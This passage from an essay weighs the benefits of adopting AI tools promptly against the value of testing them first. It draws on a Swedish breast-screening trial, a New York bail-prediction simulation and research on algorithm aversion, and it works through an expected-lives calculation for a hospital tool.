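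In a randomized Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with an AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. They also had 44% fewer readings to do. In a country that screens a million women a year, waiting a year to adopt the system would mean finding about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have made the women ill, so that figure overstates the harm of waiting.

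Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a possible harm of this kind in bail decisions. In 2018 they estimated that if New York City judges had followed an algorithm's predictions, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer defendants before trial without more defendants failing to appear in court. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because it comes from a simulation. It is also based mainly on one outcome, and judges may care about others.

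Overstating one system's ability can make people reject a better system. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. A doctor who got used to ignoring the first Epic model's alerts may likewise ignore alerts from the second, which are right about twice as often.

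So it is worth testing a system before relying on it, but the test shouldn't last too long. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that a tool works and would save two lives a month. Otherwise it would distract the staff and cost one life a month. If the hospital adopts the tool untested and keeps it for five years, it can expect to save

60 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) = 48 lives.

If it tests the tool for three months and adopts it only if the tool works, it can expect to save 57 × 0.6 × 2, or about 68. If the test takes three years, the expected saving falls to about 29, which is less than it would save without testing. Testing saves more only if it takes less than 20 months.

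The example assumes that the test is always right and that the hospital would never notice a bad tool. Testing first is worth less if staff would soon notice, and more if the tool is more likely to be harmful. The hospital can also make testing cheaper by running the tool on current patients and recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. This can show within months how many alerts would be right, but not whether doctors would act on them.
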